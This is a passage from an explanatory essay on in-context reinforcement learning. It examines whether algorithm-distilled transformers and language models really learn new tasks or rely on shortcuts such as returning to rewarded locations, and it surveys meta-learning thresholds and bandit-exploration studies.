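As a simplified example of the effect of thinning, suppose a source's success rate rises steadily from 10% to 90% over 1,000 episodes, or 0.08 percentage points per episode. If we keep every tenth episode, 100 remain, and the success rate rises by 0.8 points from each one to the next. A model that continues this shortened record at the same pace goes from 10% to 90% in about 100 episodes.

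Even the faster improvement is too small to see in a single window. The success rate rises by 2.4 percentage points across four consecutive episodes of the thinned record, but when the true rate is 50%, chance alone typically shifts the share of successes in four episodes by about 25 points. The model can pick up the trend only by training on many windows or by using finer details, such as how directly the agent moves.

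Thinning also has a limit. Keeping every hundredth episode would leave ten, with jumps of eight points between them, and a model trained on that record would in theory need only ten episodes to learn. But the source improved by learning from the deleted episodes too, so the agent in a thinned record improves faster than its recorded experience would explain. The same is true in the separate record of one parallel copy. A model can improve that fast on a new task only if the few episodes in its own context contain enough information. Beaussant and Mounsif, who kept between one episode in four and one in ten, report that learning in context becomes unstable when too many episodes are missing.

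In a 9×9 grid, a few episodes can easily be enough to learn a task, since one reward reveals the goal's location. The tasks therefore partly explain why the copy learned so quickly. Its speed also counts against the claim that it meets the strictest standard of fidelity, which is using the same update rule internally. A3C learned slowly from a single agent's experience, while the copy learned quickly from the same kind of experience, so the copy was not making A3C's small updates.

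The comparison leaves out the experience needed to train the copy. The single-agent histories came from other agents' practice, which took about four million episodes, or some 200 million steps. Algorithm distillation saves steps on each new task only after that practice is done.

### Why the model was bad at being bad

A commenter on LessWrong was puzzled that the model learned so fast and asked why it was so bad at imitating poor performance. A model that had learned to predict entire training histories should reproduce their long clumsy stretches as well as the success at the end.

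The way steps are counted explains much of why the model seems to learn faster than its source. The source's curve counts the steps of all its parallel agents, while the model imitates the record of one. A model could match that record perfectly, including the early failures, and its curve would still rise far faster than the source's.

The commenter suggested that copying the previous episode, when it went well, might be such an easy rule that it skews the model's output. Training could well encourage this, because the source trained until it had mastered each task, and from then on each episode looked much like the last. Repetition was therefore an excellent prediction for late windows, but it is a bad one for early windows. A source that succeeds in 10% of episodes will usually follow a lucky success with a failure, and a faithful copy would too. One could test the suggestion by comparing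 how often the source and the copy succeed in the episode right after their first success, which an average learning curve does not show.

If the context were short, even an ideal predictor would skip some of the clumsy early phase. Suppose half the training windows come from an early phase with 10% success and half from a late phase with 90%, and the model can tell only whether the last episode succeeded. After a success, there is a 90% chance that the window comes from the late phase, so the model should predict an 82% chance of success in the next episode. After a failure, it should predict 18%. A lucky novice would look the same as an expert in such a short record, so the model would continue both in much the same way. The real models had more evidence of the phase, because a novice wanders and an expert heads straight for the goal.

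The commenter also suggested sampling the model's actions at a lower "temperature", which makes likely actions more likely still. At a temperature of 0.5, each probability is squared and the results are rescaled to sum to one, so a choice between 70% and 30% becomes one between about 84% and 16%. This would favour skill if skilled play is more predictable than clumsy play, but it would also make any predictable mistake more likely, such as going back to the wrong square every time. Laskin and colleagues say they sampled actions from the model's predictions, and they do not credit their results to a lowered temperature.

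Distilled models keep some of their sources' faults. *Distilling Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for In-Context Model-Based Planning* describes them as inheriting suboptimal behaviour, mainly because the algorithms they imitate update gradually. Beaussant and Mounsif warned that the sharp swings in performance of some source algorithms might reappear in the copy, and they considered stability when choosing a source for each robot. The copies were evidently better than their sources at some things while still imitating them.

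### Going back to where the reward was

The LessWrong post's objection is that the tasks within each environment differ very little, which is true however fast the model learned. In Dark Room, they differ only in which of the 81 squares contains the goal. The post's author was at first shocked by the paper, as were many acquaintances who pictured something like training on many Atari games and then learning a new one.

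Once the context includes an episode that reached the goal, it shows where the goal is. The post argued that the model needs only a short rule: go to the square where an earlier episode earned a reward, or wander if none did. The author strongly suspected that the models had learned roughly this rule, with a few refinements. For example, a model might act more clumsily when its context seems to come from a clumsy agent, or try a different part of the room after a failed episode. Such a rule doesn't involve general-purpose planning or weighing exploration against exploitation.

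The rule has no gradual phase, but it can still produce a smooth learning curve when results are averaged over many runs. Suppose a wandering agent has a 5% chance of finding the goal in each episode and, once it has found it, returns every time. Each run jumps from failure to success, but the average success rate rises gradually, to 40% after ten episodes and 92% after fifty. The published averages therefore cannot distinguish gradual learning from a rule that depends on one lucky episode.

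A model that merely returns to old rewards needs several episodes of context as much as a general learner does, so this need does not distinguish them either. In Key-to-Door, if the context window is exactly one episode long and the agent finds the key on step 10, that step drops out of the context by about step 10 of the next episode, perhaps before the agent has got back to the key's position. A window of two to four episodes solves this problem.

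The failure of the model trained on experts looks like better evidence for real learning, since both models had long contexts but only one was trained on records of learning. Laskin and colleagues explain that the expert-trained model had never seen exploration, which it needed to find the goal. The post's author agreed, but added that every expert episode ended in a reward, so the rewards carried no information and the model could not learn to respond to them. It would probably pick some goal from its training data and keep walking there, whether or not it was rewarded. The two-armed machine gave a similar result when the records came only from experts who knew the better arm.

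On the post's account, learning histories help because they contain failures as well as successes. One could test this directly by training a model on records that join aimless wandering to expert play, with no gradual improvement in between. If that model learned new Dark Room tasks equally well, the learning in the original histories would have been unnecessary. The experiment with partial records also fits the post's account, because any record in which the source reached the goal shows where the goal is, and better records are more likely to include such an episode.

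### How far the objection reaches

The objection is strongest in Dark Room. No goal is more than eight moves from the centre, so an agent that remembers the rewarded square can reach it with at least twelve steps to spare. Because the start never changes, the agent could follow an even simpler rule and repeat the moves that worked last time. Testing on new goals rules out a memorised route for each goal, but not a rule that works for any square. Tests with this weakness are still common. *From Weak Data to Strong Policy* (2026) uses a 10×10 version with 80 goals for training and 20 for testing, and describes the environment as a standard benchmark.

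The search for the first reward in Dark Room remains to be explained. Even an ideal searcher would need at least four episodes of 20 moves to cover the 81 squares, so remembering which squares it had already tried would help a great deal. In the larger 17×17 room, the models explored better when Laskin and colleagues used label smoothing. This technique lowers the training target for the recorded action, here from 100% to 84%, and raises the target for each of the other four actions, here to 4%. Some of the models' exploration may therefore have come from the added randomness instead of from the source algorithm.

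Larger rooms require more search and memory. *Retrieval-Augmented Decision Transformer* (2024) reran algorithm distillation in rooms of up to 40×20 squares, with episodes of up to 800 steps, and found little improvement from one episode to the next. The paper's own model, which can look up stored experience, learned to imitate a successful episode placed in its context and to avoid the route of an unsuccessful one. A network can evidently learn in Dark Room the sort of copying that the post describes, although this network had a different design and training.

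In Key-to-Door, the agent has to visit the key before the door, so returning to a single rewarded square is not enough. *N-Gram Induction Heads for In-Context RL* (2024) notes that the agent has to remember whether it has collected the key, because its observations don't show this. It also can't just repeat old moves, because its starting square is random. But a slightly longer rule covers the task: go to where the first reward was, then to where the second was, and wander if either location is still unknown.

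Laskin and colleagues present the 6,561 combinations as a test of generalisation, and performance on the test tasks did depend on the number of training tasks. Models trained on 1, 9 or 18 tasks did not improve on test tasks, those trained on 37, 75 or 151 improved somewhat, and those trained on 1,212 or 2,424 did best. With 18 training tasks, the key appears in at most 18 of the 81 squares, and a network may do well by memorising routes. With 1,212, each square holds the key about 15 times on average and the door about as often, so an unseen task is a new pairing of two familiar locations. Success on such a task is good evidence that the model isn't relying on memorised pairs, but the two-reward rule would work equally well for new pairs.

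Returning to the reward is harder in Watermaze because the model has no coordinates and has to recognise a place from images and steer towards it. The paper's final scores suggest that it did this fairly well, but training can build those perception and navigation skills into the weights. Only the reward's location still changes from one task to the next, and a single rewarded episode reveals it. If the starting view is always the same, repeating the earlier actions might be enough.

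The objection is weakest for the switched ten-armed machine. A model that had only learned to prefer odd arms would have failed the test, and the distilled model did nearly as well as UCB. If the arms pay out at random, as on the two-armed machine, one win is also weak evidence about which arm is best. Suppose one arm pays 90% of the time and the other nine pay 10%. A rule that stays after a win and moves to the next arm after a loss averages ten pulls on the good arm before leaving it, then ten pulls on the other nine combined. It wins half the time, compared with 18% for random choice and 90% for an agent that already knows the best arm. To come close to UCB on such a machine, a model would have to combine evidence from many pulls.

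However, the switch is a milder change than it sounds. Even arms had been favoured in about 5% of the training data. UCB also chooses arms by their results so far, not their numbers, so an accurate copy would not favour odd arms. RL² is trained for reward, and expecting odd arms to be good increased reward in its training tasks, which probably explains why it performed less well after the switch. The result is good evidence that the model copied a rule for weighing results on a ten-armed machine. That rule is a narrow learning algorithm, in the sense of a policy that depends on a long history. The scores do not show whether the model matched UCB choice by choice.

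### A task of a different kind

The post also says that if a model trained on Dark Room could learn in context to collect keys and unlock boxes, this would be strong evidence of a fairly general reinforcement learning algorithm inside it, and so of internal optimisation. The Key-to-Door result does not meet this standard, because the model tested had trained on other Key-to-Door tasks.

Key-to-Door would still be a convenient place to start, because it uses the same 9×9 grid and could keep the same five actions, so researchers could test a Dark Room model on it without changing the model. A model that only returns to rewards should find the key, then go back to it in every later episode and stay there, collecting one point per episode and never looking for the door. A general learner should discover that staying at the key earns nothing more and start searching again. The two models' behavior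 would differ within a few dozen steps of the first reward.

Later researchers have moved towards tests of this kind. *Filtering Learning Histories Enhances In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2025) includes a dark room in which the effects of the five actions are shuffled, giving 120 tasks. An agent has to work out how to move before it can return to any location. *Context Value Informed In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calls Dark Room too simple to establish generalisation and tests on types of task absent from training.

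Success on the proposed test would be much more informative than failure. The records from Dark Room contain no case in which a square gives a reward once and then stops, so a model could predict them perfectly without being able to handle such a case. A3C could learn both tasks, but only because it would keep changing its weights after the switch. A Dark Room model that stayed at the key would have failed to copy A3C's generality, but it might still have learned a competent method for searching a room and remembering what it found.

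## When does training produce a general learner and when a shortcut?

Training a model only on Dark Room doesn't require it to learn anything beyond what that task demands. What a sequence model learns depends on the tasks in its training data, how long it trains and how much it can store. The clearest evidence comes from tasks simpler than reinforcement learning, where researchers can calculate an ideal learner's predictions and compare them with a trained model's.

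### Why prediction rewards learning

Meta-learning means training a system on many tasks so that it becomes better at learning new ones. In the memory-based kind, the system adapts to a new task through its memory or context and leaves its weights alone. Ortega, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies*, explain why training such a system merely to predict can be enough. Suppose that each training sequence comes from one task, drawn at random, and that nothing tells the network which task it is. To predict the next item well, the network has to infer the task from the sequence so far. The prediction with the lowest average penalty is

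π*(x_t | x_<t) = Σ_θ P(θ | x_<t) P(x_t | θ, x_<t).

Here θ is a task, x_<t is everything before step t, and x_t is the next item. The ideal predictor averages each task's probabilities for x_t, weighting each task by its probability given the history. By Bayes' rule, that weight is proportional to P(θ) P(x_<t | θ), the task's frequency in training times the probability that it would have produced this history. This predictor is ideal because the usual log penalty is lowest when predictions match true frequencies. The network isn't given θ, so it has to match the frequencies of the whole mixture of tasks.

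Suppose the training data are sequences of flips from two equally common kinds of coin. The first lands heads 80% of the time and the second 20%. After heads, heads, tails, the first coin is four times as probable as the second, so the ideal forecast for another head is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68%. If a head follows, the odds in favor of the first coin rise to 16 to 1 and the forecast rises to 76%. The forecasts improve with experience even though the rule that produces them stays fixed.

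This sort of learning can be very fast. Ortega and colleagues cite a bound on how much more the ideal predictor loses over a whole sequence than a predictor that knew the task from the start. For a task with prior probability P(θ), the extra loss is at most −log P(θ). With 1,024 equally common tasks, the bound is ten bits however long the sequence is, which equals the loss from predicting ten fair coin flips.

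The argument holds only if the network can represent the ideal predictor, its memory keeps what matters about the past, and training finds the right weights. *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (2025) says that if a network is expressive enough and its training converges fully, its predictions are nearly indistinguishable from those of an explicit Bayesian predictor.

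In *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020) tested the theory on ten prediction tasks and four gambling tasks with two arms, all simple enough for them to compute the best possible behaviour. They used recurrent networks, which carry a memory forward from step to step, and episodes of 20 steps. For the gambling tasks, they trained the networks to earn reward and compared them with the policy that has the highest expected reward given the agent's uncertainty. The trained networks' predictions and rewards were almost indistinguishable from those of the ideal agents.

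Mikulik and colleagues also tried to translate the internal states of each network into those of the ideal agent, and vice versa. The ideal agent reproduced the network's outputs well, but the network reproduced the ideal agent's outputs less reliably. They suspect the networks stored more information than they needed. An ideal coin predictor stores only the number of heads and tails, while a network may also store their order. In the gambling tasks, even the states of untrained networks translated fairly well, so the match in behaviour is better evidence than the match in internal states.

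In these experiments, every episode drew a new task from a continuous range, such as any payout rate between 0 and 1, so the networks had no list of tasks to memorise. Real training data usually contain a limited set of tasks, and the ideal predictor for such data may learn poorly on tasks outside that set.

### Recognising a task and learning one

Suppose a fair coin lands heads 55 times and tails 45 times in its first 100 tosses. For the two-coin predictor, the surplus of ten heads makes the 80% coin about a million times as probable as the 20% coin, so it forecasts an 80% chance of heads on the next toss. A predictor with a uniform prior over all possible coins would forecast 56/102, or 55%. Both predictors apply the same formula correctly, but the two-coin predictor gave the fair coin a prior probability of zero, which no amount of evidence can raise.

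On familiar coins, the two-coin predictor does better than the other predictor because it needs only a few tosses to tell the two coins apart. Both predictors improve with more tosses. A model can therefore show a rising learning curve on training tasks even if it can only recognise tasks it has seen before. Such recognition is the kind of shortcut that matters here, and only unfamiliar tasks can expose it.

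Kirsch, Harrison and colleagues (2022), in *General-Purpose In-Context Learning by Meta-Learning Transformers*, observed the transition between shortcuts and general learning. They made tasks from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. For each task, they applied a random linear transformation to the pixels and shuffled the labels, so that a 3 might be labelled 7. A transformer received a series of transformed images with their labels and had to label the next image. The researchers varied the number of tasks and the size of the network.

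With few tasks, the transformer memorised them. It labelled images from those tasks correctly at once and gained nothing from further examples. With more tasks, it improved as examples accumulated, but only on tasks from its training set. With 8,192 tasks or more, a large enough network became a general learner and improved even on scramblings that were not in its training set. After training only on digits, it also learned to classify the pictures of clothing in Fashion MNIST as accurately as a model trained on them.

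The learner was general but not especially strong. After 99 examples, it correctly labelled about 74% of digits in new scramblings, 62% of clothing images, 53% of a set of Japanese characters and 19% of small colour photographs, where guessing would give 10%. Ordinary gradient descent, run on the same number of examples, scored lower on all four: 70%, 51%, 38% and 15%.

Kirsch and colleagues explain the change by where each strategy stores information. A network that memorises tasks stores them in its weights, and the number of tasks a plain classifier could fit, when given one image at a time, grew only in proportion to its size. A network that learns in context must store what it learns in its activations. Across several types of network, the size of this working memory predicted learning ability much better than the number of weights did. A recurrent network, which had to compress all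 the examples into a fixed memory, scored only 25% on the digits.

More tasks did not always help within a fixed training budget. With many tasks, training could stall for around 35,000 steps before performance suddenly improved, and some runs were still stuck when they ended at 50,000. Larger batches shortened the stall. Using a single order of labels in part of each batch also shortened it, by giving the model something easy to memorise first. The model still went on to learn generally, even when the easy part was large. Memorisation can therefore be a step towards general learning as well as an alternative to it, and Kirsch and colleagues suspect that language data contain many such easy parts.

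### Why extra training can favour either strategy

Regression allows a sharper comparison because both strategies have exact formulas. In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) trained transformers on tasks, each defined by a hidden list of eight weights. The model received up to 16 examples, each an input with a noisy output, and had to predict each output from the examples before it. They drew M weight lists from a normal distribution and used only those in training.

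The memorising strategy averages the M stored lists, giving most weight to those that fit the examples so far. The generalising strategy is ridge regression, which ignores the stored lists and calculates

w = (XᵀX + σ²I)⁻¹ Xᵀy,

where X holds the inputs, y the outputs, σ² is the variance of the noise and I is the identity matrix. This is ordinary least squares with a pull towards zero, and it is the best estimate when the weights can be any draw from the normal distribution.

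Models trained on up to about 64 tasks matched the memorising strategy and did badly on new tasks. As the number of tasks grew, the models moved towards ridge regression. Training on more sequences from the same tasks made the model more like the memoriser when there were 16,384 tasks or fewer, but more like ridge regression when there were 32,768 or more, even though every sequence still came from one of the training tasks. The standard training run with 32,768 tasks repeated each task about 3,900 times.

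Raventós and colleagues tested whether the transformer was only remembering its training tasks imprecisely, so that its blurred memories happened to cover new ones. They blurred the memoriser's stored lists by the amount that worked best on new tasks, and the transformer still beat it. The training tasks also didn't need to cover the space of possible tasks. When the number of weights in each task rose from 8 to 32, the threshold rose only about fourfold, while the space of possible weight lists grew exponentially. Weight decay, which penalises large weights in the network, lowered the threshold, and adding capacity to a small network raised it.

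The finding is compatible with the Bayesian account, even though the paper's title calls the learning non-Bayesian. The account predicts that a model will memorise the training tasks if training fully succeeds, because memorising gives the lowest possible penalty on those tasks. These models became general learners because their training fell slightly short of that minimum.

Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, offer a reason why they should fall short in this particular direction. They trained transformers on regression, on a classification task and on predicting the next ball from an urn, while varying the number of tasks and the length of training. In all three settings, behaviour moved between a memorising and a generalising predictor, and the researchers modelled it as a weighted average of the two. In their model the logarithm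 of the odds in favour of memorising is

η = γ N^(1−α) ΔL(D) − ΔK(D)^β.

N is the number of training steps and D is the number of tasks. ΔL is the memoriser's advantage in average loss on the training tasks, and ΔK^β is the penalty for its greater complexity. The researchers estimated complexity by compressing the code and data that each predictor needs. A memoriser must store every task, so its complexity grows with D. The constants α, β and γ come from fitting the formula to the trained models.

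Early in training N is small, the complexity penalty dominates, and the model generalises. As N grows, the memoriser's lower loss counts for more and may eventually win. This explains a puzzling pattern that several groups had observed, in which a model first learns a general method and later loses it. Setting η to zero gives the moment of the switch:

N* = [ΔK(D)^β / (γ ΔL(D))]^(1/(1−α)).

If α were 0.5, doubling the ratio in the brackets would quadruple the training needed. With very many tasks, the memoriser's advantage ΔL may shrink almost to zero, and the switch might then never happen.

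With only three fitted constants per setting, the formula accounted for about 97% of the variation in the models' regression predictions and agreed with 92% of their classifications. But it assumes that only two strategies compete, and Wurgaft and colleagues tested it on sequences from the training tasks, so it may not predict behaviour on new tasks. They also found that wider networks memorised more, which is consistent with a weaker penalty on complexity.

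The two groups report different results for models trained on many tasks. Raventós and colleagues found that models above the threshold kept approaching ridge regression, even when the researchers trained small models four times as long. In the urn task, Wurgaft and colleagues saw models drift slowly towards memorising at high task diversity as well. If this drift is general, a threshold measured at the end of training depends partly on when the researchers stopped training.

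### A race and a limit on storage

In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) found two different thresholds. They trained a two-layer transformer on data from Markov chains, processes in which the next state depends only on the current one. Each chain had ten states and its own table of transition probabilities, and the researchers varied the number of chains, K, in the training set.

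The model can predict the next state by finding earlier occurrences of the current state in its context and counting what followed them, which works for any chain. It can also identify which training chain it is reading and recall that chain's table of transition probabilities. In a sequence of 256 steps, each state occurs only about 26 times on average, so counting gives rough estimates of the ten probabilities for the next state, whereas a correctly recalled table is as accurate as the model's memory of it. Recognizing the chain therefore helps on familiar chains, particularly when the context is short.

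All the models began with a crude method that used only the overall frequency of each state. Models trained on fewer than about 94 chains then memorised them, without ever learning to count transitions. With more chains, the models learned to count first, then gradually memorised the chains and lost the ability to handle new ones. The delay before memorisation grew steeply as the number of chains approached about 7,000. Extrapolating this trend suggests that models trained on more chains than that would keep generalising indefinitely. A separate estimate, based on the share of chains the models memorised, put the limit nearer 5,000.

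The lower threshold arises because memorisation and counting compete during training. Whichever part of the network starts to predict well first receives more of the training signal, which leaves less for the other. More chains slow memorisation but hardly affect the time it takes to learn to count. Gibson and colleagues tested this explanation by changing the speed of each process. Slowing the growth of the counting mechanism roughly doubled the threshold. Speeding up memorisation, by giving part of the network the identity of the chain it was reading, raised the threshold about tenfold. Near 94 chains, the same data and architecture can produce either a general learner or a shortcut. In 64 runs that differed only in their random starting weights, some networks soon learned to count and the rest had not done so after 50,000 steps.

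The upper threshold appears to come from limited storage. Seven thousand chains have 630,000 independent transition probabilities, and the network must store them and retrieve the right ones. In a simplified model of the memorising mechanism, the threshold fell tenfold when one layer was removed from the part that turns a recognised chain into predictions.

Gibson and colleagues observed recognition inside the network. The memorising models compress the context into a single vector that represents the chain. When the researchers copied that vector from one sequence into another, the model began to predict the second sequence with the first one's transition table. The same mechanism can also generalise if the vector is large enough and the training chains are varied enough, because the vector can then carry the transition statistics themselves instead of the identity of a stored chain. Finding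 that a model summarises its context in this way is therefore not enough to tell whether it is a general learner or a recogniser.

### From prediction to trial and error

Predicting an agent's actions is more complicated because they may reveal what the agent knows. Ortega and colleagues show that a network can learn Thompson sampling by predicting the actions of experts who know the task, as long as it does not treat its own actions as if an expert had chosen them.

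A network trained only on records of such experts makes this mistake. On the two-armed machine, it keeps pulling whichever arm it tried first. Ortega and colleagues avoid this by letting the network choose the actions during training, while the expert only supplies the target for each prediction. The training histories then include the network's own wrong choices. Lee and colleagues train on optimal actions, which also separates the choices from the targets when the past pulls in the context come from someone who did not know the better arm.

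Learning histories avoid the problem in another way, because the source algorithm doesn't know the task either. If the context h contains everything the source based its choices on, then knowing the task θ would not help to predict its next action a, so P(a | h, θ) = P(a | h). In this ideal case, memorising the training tasks doesn't help, which seems to favour algorithm distillation over other kinds of training. Shortcuts are still possible, because a simple rule that agrees with the source on every history in the training data would score just as well as the source's algorithm.

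DeepMind's training fell short of the ideal case. The models read short windows, some records omitted episodes, and parallel copies learned from experience that a single copy's record did not include. The source's behaviour therefore often depended on information about the task that was missing from the context, and a model that recognised the task could predict that behaviour better.

Key-to-Door gives a rough idea of how much recognition helped. Suppose a window begins late in a source's training, and the agent has just picked up the key for the first time in that window. The agent will walk straight to the door, but the context has not yet shown where the door is. With 18 training tasks, most key positions belong to a single task, so the key's position usually reveals the door's. Each key position goes with about 15 doors when there are 1,212 tasks and about 30 when there are 2,424, so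 recognition still narrows the search, but by much less.

Each test task pairs a key and door in a new way, so a model that had only memorised its training tasks would look for the door in the wrong places. Performance on new pairings rose gradually with the number of training tasks, much like the change that Kirsch and colleagues and Raventós and colleagues found. But without exact predictors for comparison, we can't tell from the rewards which strategy the models trained on an intermediate number of tasks were using.

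The thresholds for regression, images and Markov chains do not carry over to other settings. Dark Room has only 81 tasks, fewer than any of those thresholds, yet DeepMind's models still found goals they had not seen in training. How many tasks a model needs depends on how hard each one is to store, how quickly the general method forms and how long training lasts.

### New tasks and new kinds of task

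Even a model far above the threshold is general only over a family of tasks. The models of Raventós and colleagues learned ridge regression because the weights in their training tasks came from a normal distribution. When the weights came from a Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and more extreme values, the models learned the best estimator for that distribution instead. In both cases the models learned the family that the training tasks came from, and nothing in the result suggests that they could fit a curve.

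The same reasoning applies to the test proposed on LessWrong, in which a Dark Room model would have to learn about keys and doors. Training on a million dark rooms of different sizes would probably produce a model that searches better, but in every room a rewarded square would keep its reward. A task in which the reward stops would therefore have a prior probability of zero. Once the reward stopped, no task in the mixture would be consistent with the history, so every weight would be zero and the Bayesian formula would give no answer. The model's next action would depend on how the network extrapolates, as Ortega and colleagues acknowledge for any combination of input and memory that never occurred in training.

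The clothing result of Kirsch and colleagues comes closest to learning a new kind of task, and they got it by training on a single collection of digits. Scrambling the images removed the spatial patterns that make digits recognizable, so the model presumably learned to compare a new image with the labelled ones, which works for shirts too. However, the task format stayed the same. The model still received inputs of the same size, chose among ten labels and saw the right answer after each example. Kirsch and colleagues list other input and output sizes as a limitation.

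An equivalent for trial and error would scramble the meaning of observations and actions, and vary the rules by which rewards appear and stop. The version of Dark Room with shuffled actions does part of this, but it keeps Dark Room's reward rule.

In the other trial-and-error experiments, the test tasks resembled the training tasks more closely than clothing resembles digits. Mikulik and colleagues drew new payout rates from the same distribution, and Laskin and colleagues used new pairings of familiar positions. Liang and Lai's SARSA layer did solve an unfamiliar cliff-walking task, but it had trained on exact SARSA updates instead of actions. None of these experiments showed a model trained only to predict actions learning a new kind of task. That fits the limits Berkes and colleagues described in January 2026.

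Training on histories from many domains is an obvious remedy, but a large number of tasks can make the training data look more diverse than it is. Suppose a model trains on a thousand tasks in each of five domains, such as mazes, card games and robot arms. It sees a thousand examples of how mazes vary, but only five examples of how domains vary. It could recognise the domain from the format of the observations alone and apply a separate method to each. Testing the model on a new maze would not reveal this, so the researchers would have to leave one domain out of training and test the model there.

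## How well do language models simulate agents that learn?

Language models train on text about mazes, card games, robot arms and almost every other subject, but that text rarely records every action and reward as an agent progresses from first attempt to mastery. The training data may therefore include a great deal about learners but few complete learning histories.

A language model could be good at learning a task but bad at imitating a learner, or the reverse. When it plays a two-armed slot machine for itself, it does well if it soon finds the better arm. When we ask it to play as a gambler who believes that a losing arm is due for a win, it does well only if it keeps going back to that arm as often, and for as long, as he would. Most experiments measure reward, which shows how well a model learns the task but not how well it imitates a learner.

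### Exploration without special training

*Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?* (Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues, 2024) tested whether language models explore without being trained to. Exploring means choosing an option that looks worse so far to learn more about it. The study used GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2, all released in 2023. Each prompt contained a description of a machine with five buttons and the results so far, and the model chose which button to press next. The best button gave a reward 60% of the time, and each of the other four did so 40% of the time. Most runs lasted 100 rounds.

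A badly worded prompt could make a capable model look incapable, so the researchers varied five features of the prompt, with two versions of each, for a total of 32 designs. The options were either buttons or advertisements, and the prompt either hinted at the need to explore or did not. It included either every past result or only each option's average and number of tries. The model had to give either one choice or a probability for each option, with or without step-by-step reasoning. GPT-4 was the best of the three models but also the most expensive, so the researchers tested it on only a representative selection of designs, with ten runs each.

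The only combination that explored well was GPT-4 with the hint, the summarised results and step-by-step reasoning. In half of its runs with the plainest prompt, GPT-4 never pressed the best button during the last 50 rounds. Thompson sampling failed this way in 1% of runs and UCB in 2%. A greedy rule, which tries each button once and then always presses the one with the highest average, failed this way in 48%.

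The greedy rule fails because one unlucky press can eliminate the best button for good. That button loses its first press 40% of the time, and there is then an 87% chance that at least one of the others has won. The best button's average is then zero while the other's stays above zero, so the rule never selects it again. This alone makes about 35% of runs fail.

The problem was not visible in the rewards after 100 rounds. GPT-4's median reward with the plainest prompt was higher than UCB's, because in the runs where it happened to settle on the best button early, it pressed that button almost every time. When the researchers extended the experiment to 500 rounds, more than 60% of runs failed and GPT-4 earned much less than either algorithm. Asking for probabilities prevented this failure but caused the opposite one, in which GPT-4 kept pressing all the buttons about equally often.

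The researchers then ran the successful prompt 40 times for 200 rounds each, and 3% of the runs failed. When the prompt listed every result instead of the averages, 12% failed. Another program therefore did part of the learning for GPT-4, much as the SARSA layer did in Liang and Lai's work. Averaging the results of five buttons is easy, but Krishnamurthy and colleagues point out that a good summary can be hard to design in a complex environment.

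### Gathering evidence and using it

Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, looked more closely at how such models fail by testing three sizes of Google's Gemma 2 on machines with ten buttons and 50 rounds. Even with step-by-step reasoning, the smallest model tried only 40% of the buttons on average, and the two larger ones 65%. Without reasoning, all three tried about 25%. The models settled on the best button they had found and tried hardly any new ones after the first ten rounds. When the researchers had the largest model try every button first, it did almost as well as UCB, so it could use the evidence once it had tried them all.

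The smallest model also tended to repeat common choices. If one button appeared many times in the record, the model pressed it 96% of the time, regardless of the reward. The largest model did so 14% of the time. Schmied and colleagues suggest that this tendency comes from training on prediction, which seems plausible because repetition is often the best forecast, as it was for the late windows in DeepMind's learning histories.

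More recent models still gather evidence less well than they use it. In a game from *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* (Guiomar, Torre and colleagues, 2026), one of four buttons shows red 90% of the time and the others show red 50% of the time. The player presses buttons for two to fifteen rounds, then names the biased one. The presses earn nothing, so they are useful only for the information they provide. One red from button A raises the probability that A is the biased button from 25% to 37.5%, and one green lowers it to about 6%. The game also blocks some buttons in each round, which forces players to consider alternatives.

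The best policy is to always press the available button most likely to be the biased one. A player who does this and then names the most probable button wins 67.8% of games. The 46 people who completed the experiment won about 61%, and the best language models did about as well.

Guiomar and colleagues calculated how often each player would have won by drawing the best conclusion from the presses it made. The gap between that figure and 67.8% measures the loss from poor presses, and the gap between that figure and the player's actual win rate measures the loss from poor conclusions. In eight models tested with both short and long reasoning, long reasoning reduced the loss from poor conclusions by 10.9 percentage points but the loss from poor presses by only 3.0. With long reasoning, several models drew conclusions at least as well as people did. Every model chose its presses less well than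 people did, and the difference was statistically significant in all but one condition. In this game, at least, imitation of human habits can't explain why the models explored badly.

Language models also respond to details that a bandit algorithm ignores. In *Semantic Bandits*, Austin, Suleman and Cheung (2026) gave models three arms and varied the arms' names. In the version without noise, the arms paid exactly 75, 50 and 25, so one pull of each was enough to find the best. The researchers measured regret, the reward lost by not always choosing the best arm, scaled so that always choosing the worst arm scores 1. With random strings as names, Qwen3-32B scored about 0.16 and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite 0.15, compared with 0.15 for UCB. OLMo-3.1-32B did worse, scoring from 0.29 to 0.47.

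The researchers then named the worst arm "Highest", the middle arm "Intermediate" and the best arm "Lowest". Qwen's regret rose to between 0.71 and 0.90, Gemini's to between 0.17 and 0.27, and OLMo's to between 0.79 and 1.00. At 1.00, OLMo was pulling "Highest" practically every time and collecting 25. Trusting the names is reasonable if names are usually accurate, and Qwen lost almost nothing when they were. However, checking the other two arms would have taken only two pulls.

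The models also explored much more when every reward was lowered by 100, so that the arms gave −25, −50 and −75. UCB would behave the same either way, because it only compares the arms. Austin and colleagues suggest that the models' choices depend on how rewards compare with a scale learned from the training text. A model may therefore match UCB on one version of a problem but not on a mathematically equivalent one.

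### Training models to explore

In *EVOLvE*, Nie, Su and colleagues (2024) applied algorithm distillation to language models. They wrote out UCB's learning histories as text and fine-tuned Gemini 1.5 Flash (trained it further) on them.

Before this training, Flash learned very little from experience. Between rounds 100 and 1,000, the share of its choices that went to the best arm rose only from 9.3% to 10.7%, even with a summary of past results in the prompt. UCB's share rose from 32.7% to 65.0%.

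The researchers compared methods on 16 bandit problems by win rate, the share of comparisons with other methods in which a method earned significantly more. Training on about 50 UCB histories raised Flash's win rate from 27.7% to 65.6%. Without fine-tuning, the larger Gemini 1.5 Pro reached 60.0% at best, while UCB itself reached 90.6%. Some of the improvement carried over to harder problems. When trained on easy problems with five arms, Flash had a win rate of 48.4% on hard problems with twenty, compared with 34.0% for the original model given summarised results.

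Film recommendation was harder, because the best choice depended on the user. Fine-tuning on plain histories gave a win rate of only 28.6%. The rate rose to 89.3%, close to the source algorithm's 96.4%, when the prompts also contained the algorithm's current estimate and exploration bonus for each film. But the model then only had to add two numbers for each film and pick the largest total, so most of the learning happened outside the model.

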